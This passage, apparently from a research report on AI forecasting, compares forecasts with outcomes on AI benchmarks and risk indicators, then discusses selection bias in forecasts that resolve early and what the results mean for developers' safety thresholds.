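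| RE-Bench, start of 2026 | 0.73 | 1.13 | Above | 0.40 | Apollo Research |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% | Below | 7 points | Epoch AI |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% | Above | 20 points | Epoch AI |
| RE-Bench, end of 2025 | 1.1 | 1.13 | Above | 0.03 | Epoch AI |
| OSWorld, end of 2025 | 60% | 72.6% | Above | 13 points | Epoch AI |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% | Above | 1 point | Epoch AI |
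| OpenAI's biological and related risk level rises in 2025 | 30% likely | It rose | Above | Brier score 0.49 | Epoch AI |
| Ceiling for 50% time horizon | Just under 4 hours | 4.8 hours by December 2025 | Above | About 1 hour or more | Ge and colleagues |
| Doubling time of cyber horizon | 8 months, then 4.7 | Faster than both | Above | Not measurable | AISI |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard), 2026 | 14% | At least 33% | Above | At least 19 points | Forecasting Research Institute |
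| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours by May | Open | Open | Forecasting Research Institute |
| AI matches top virology team | After 2030 | By April 2025 | Above | More than 5 years | Forecasting Research Institute |
| Novices with AI finish core laboratory tasks | 27% | 5.2% | Below | 22 points | Parry and colleagues |

Most rows are marked "above", but they are not independent. The first six cover only three benchmarks, and the forecasts from Apollo's curve and the survey's participants had similar errors on two of them. If Cybench happened to suit the systems of late 2025, that alone would explain two of the larger misses.

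Some forecasts are also in the table because they were proved wrong early. A forecast that an event will happen in 2030 can prove too late at any time before then, but nobody can show that it was too early until 2030 has passed. Suppose a panel makes 100 unbiased forecasts of events five years away, with errors that have a standard deviation of 2.5 years. After two years, about 12 of the events will have happened, each at least three years ahead of its forecast. A reviewer who looked only at those 12 would conclude that the panel badly underestimates progress. This effect could explain some of the prominence of both the virology and LiveCodeBench Pro results.

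Question sets with fixed closing dates avoid this problem because they include events that happened late or not at all. Four of the five median benchmark forecasts in the AI Digest survey were too low, two of them only slightly. *Assessing near-term accuracy* covers a much more varied set of 38 questions from a 2022 tournament with 169 participants, all resolved by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress in AI but overestimated progress in climate technology, so their low AI forecasts don't seem to come from a general tendency to underestimate technological progress.

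The evidence suggests that forecasters tend to underestimate AI benchmark scores, though this tendency seems weaker among those who already expect rapid progress. It does not justify moving every forecast of a dangerous threshold earlier, because forecasters expected too much in the laboratory trial, the only result in the table that measures what people achieved with AI's help. A developer whose threshold is a score on a hacking test has good reason to plan for crossing it earlier than forecast. For a threshold based on novices' success in a laboratory, the only evidence is one trial, which used models that are now more than a year old.
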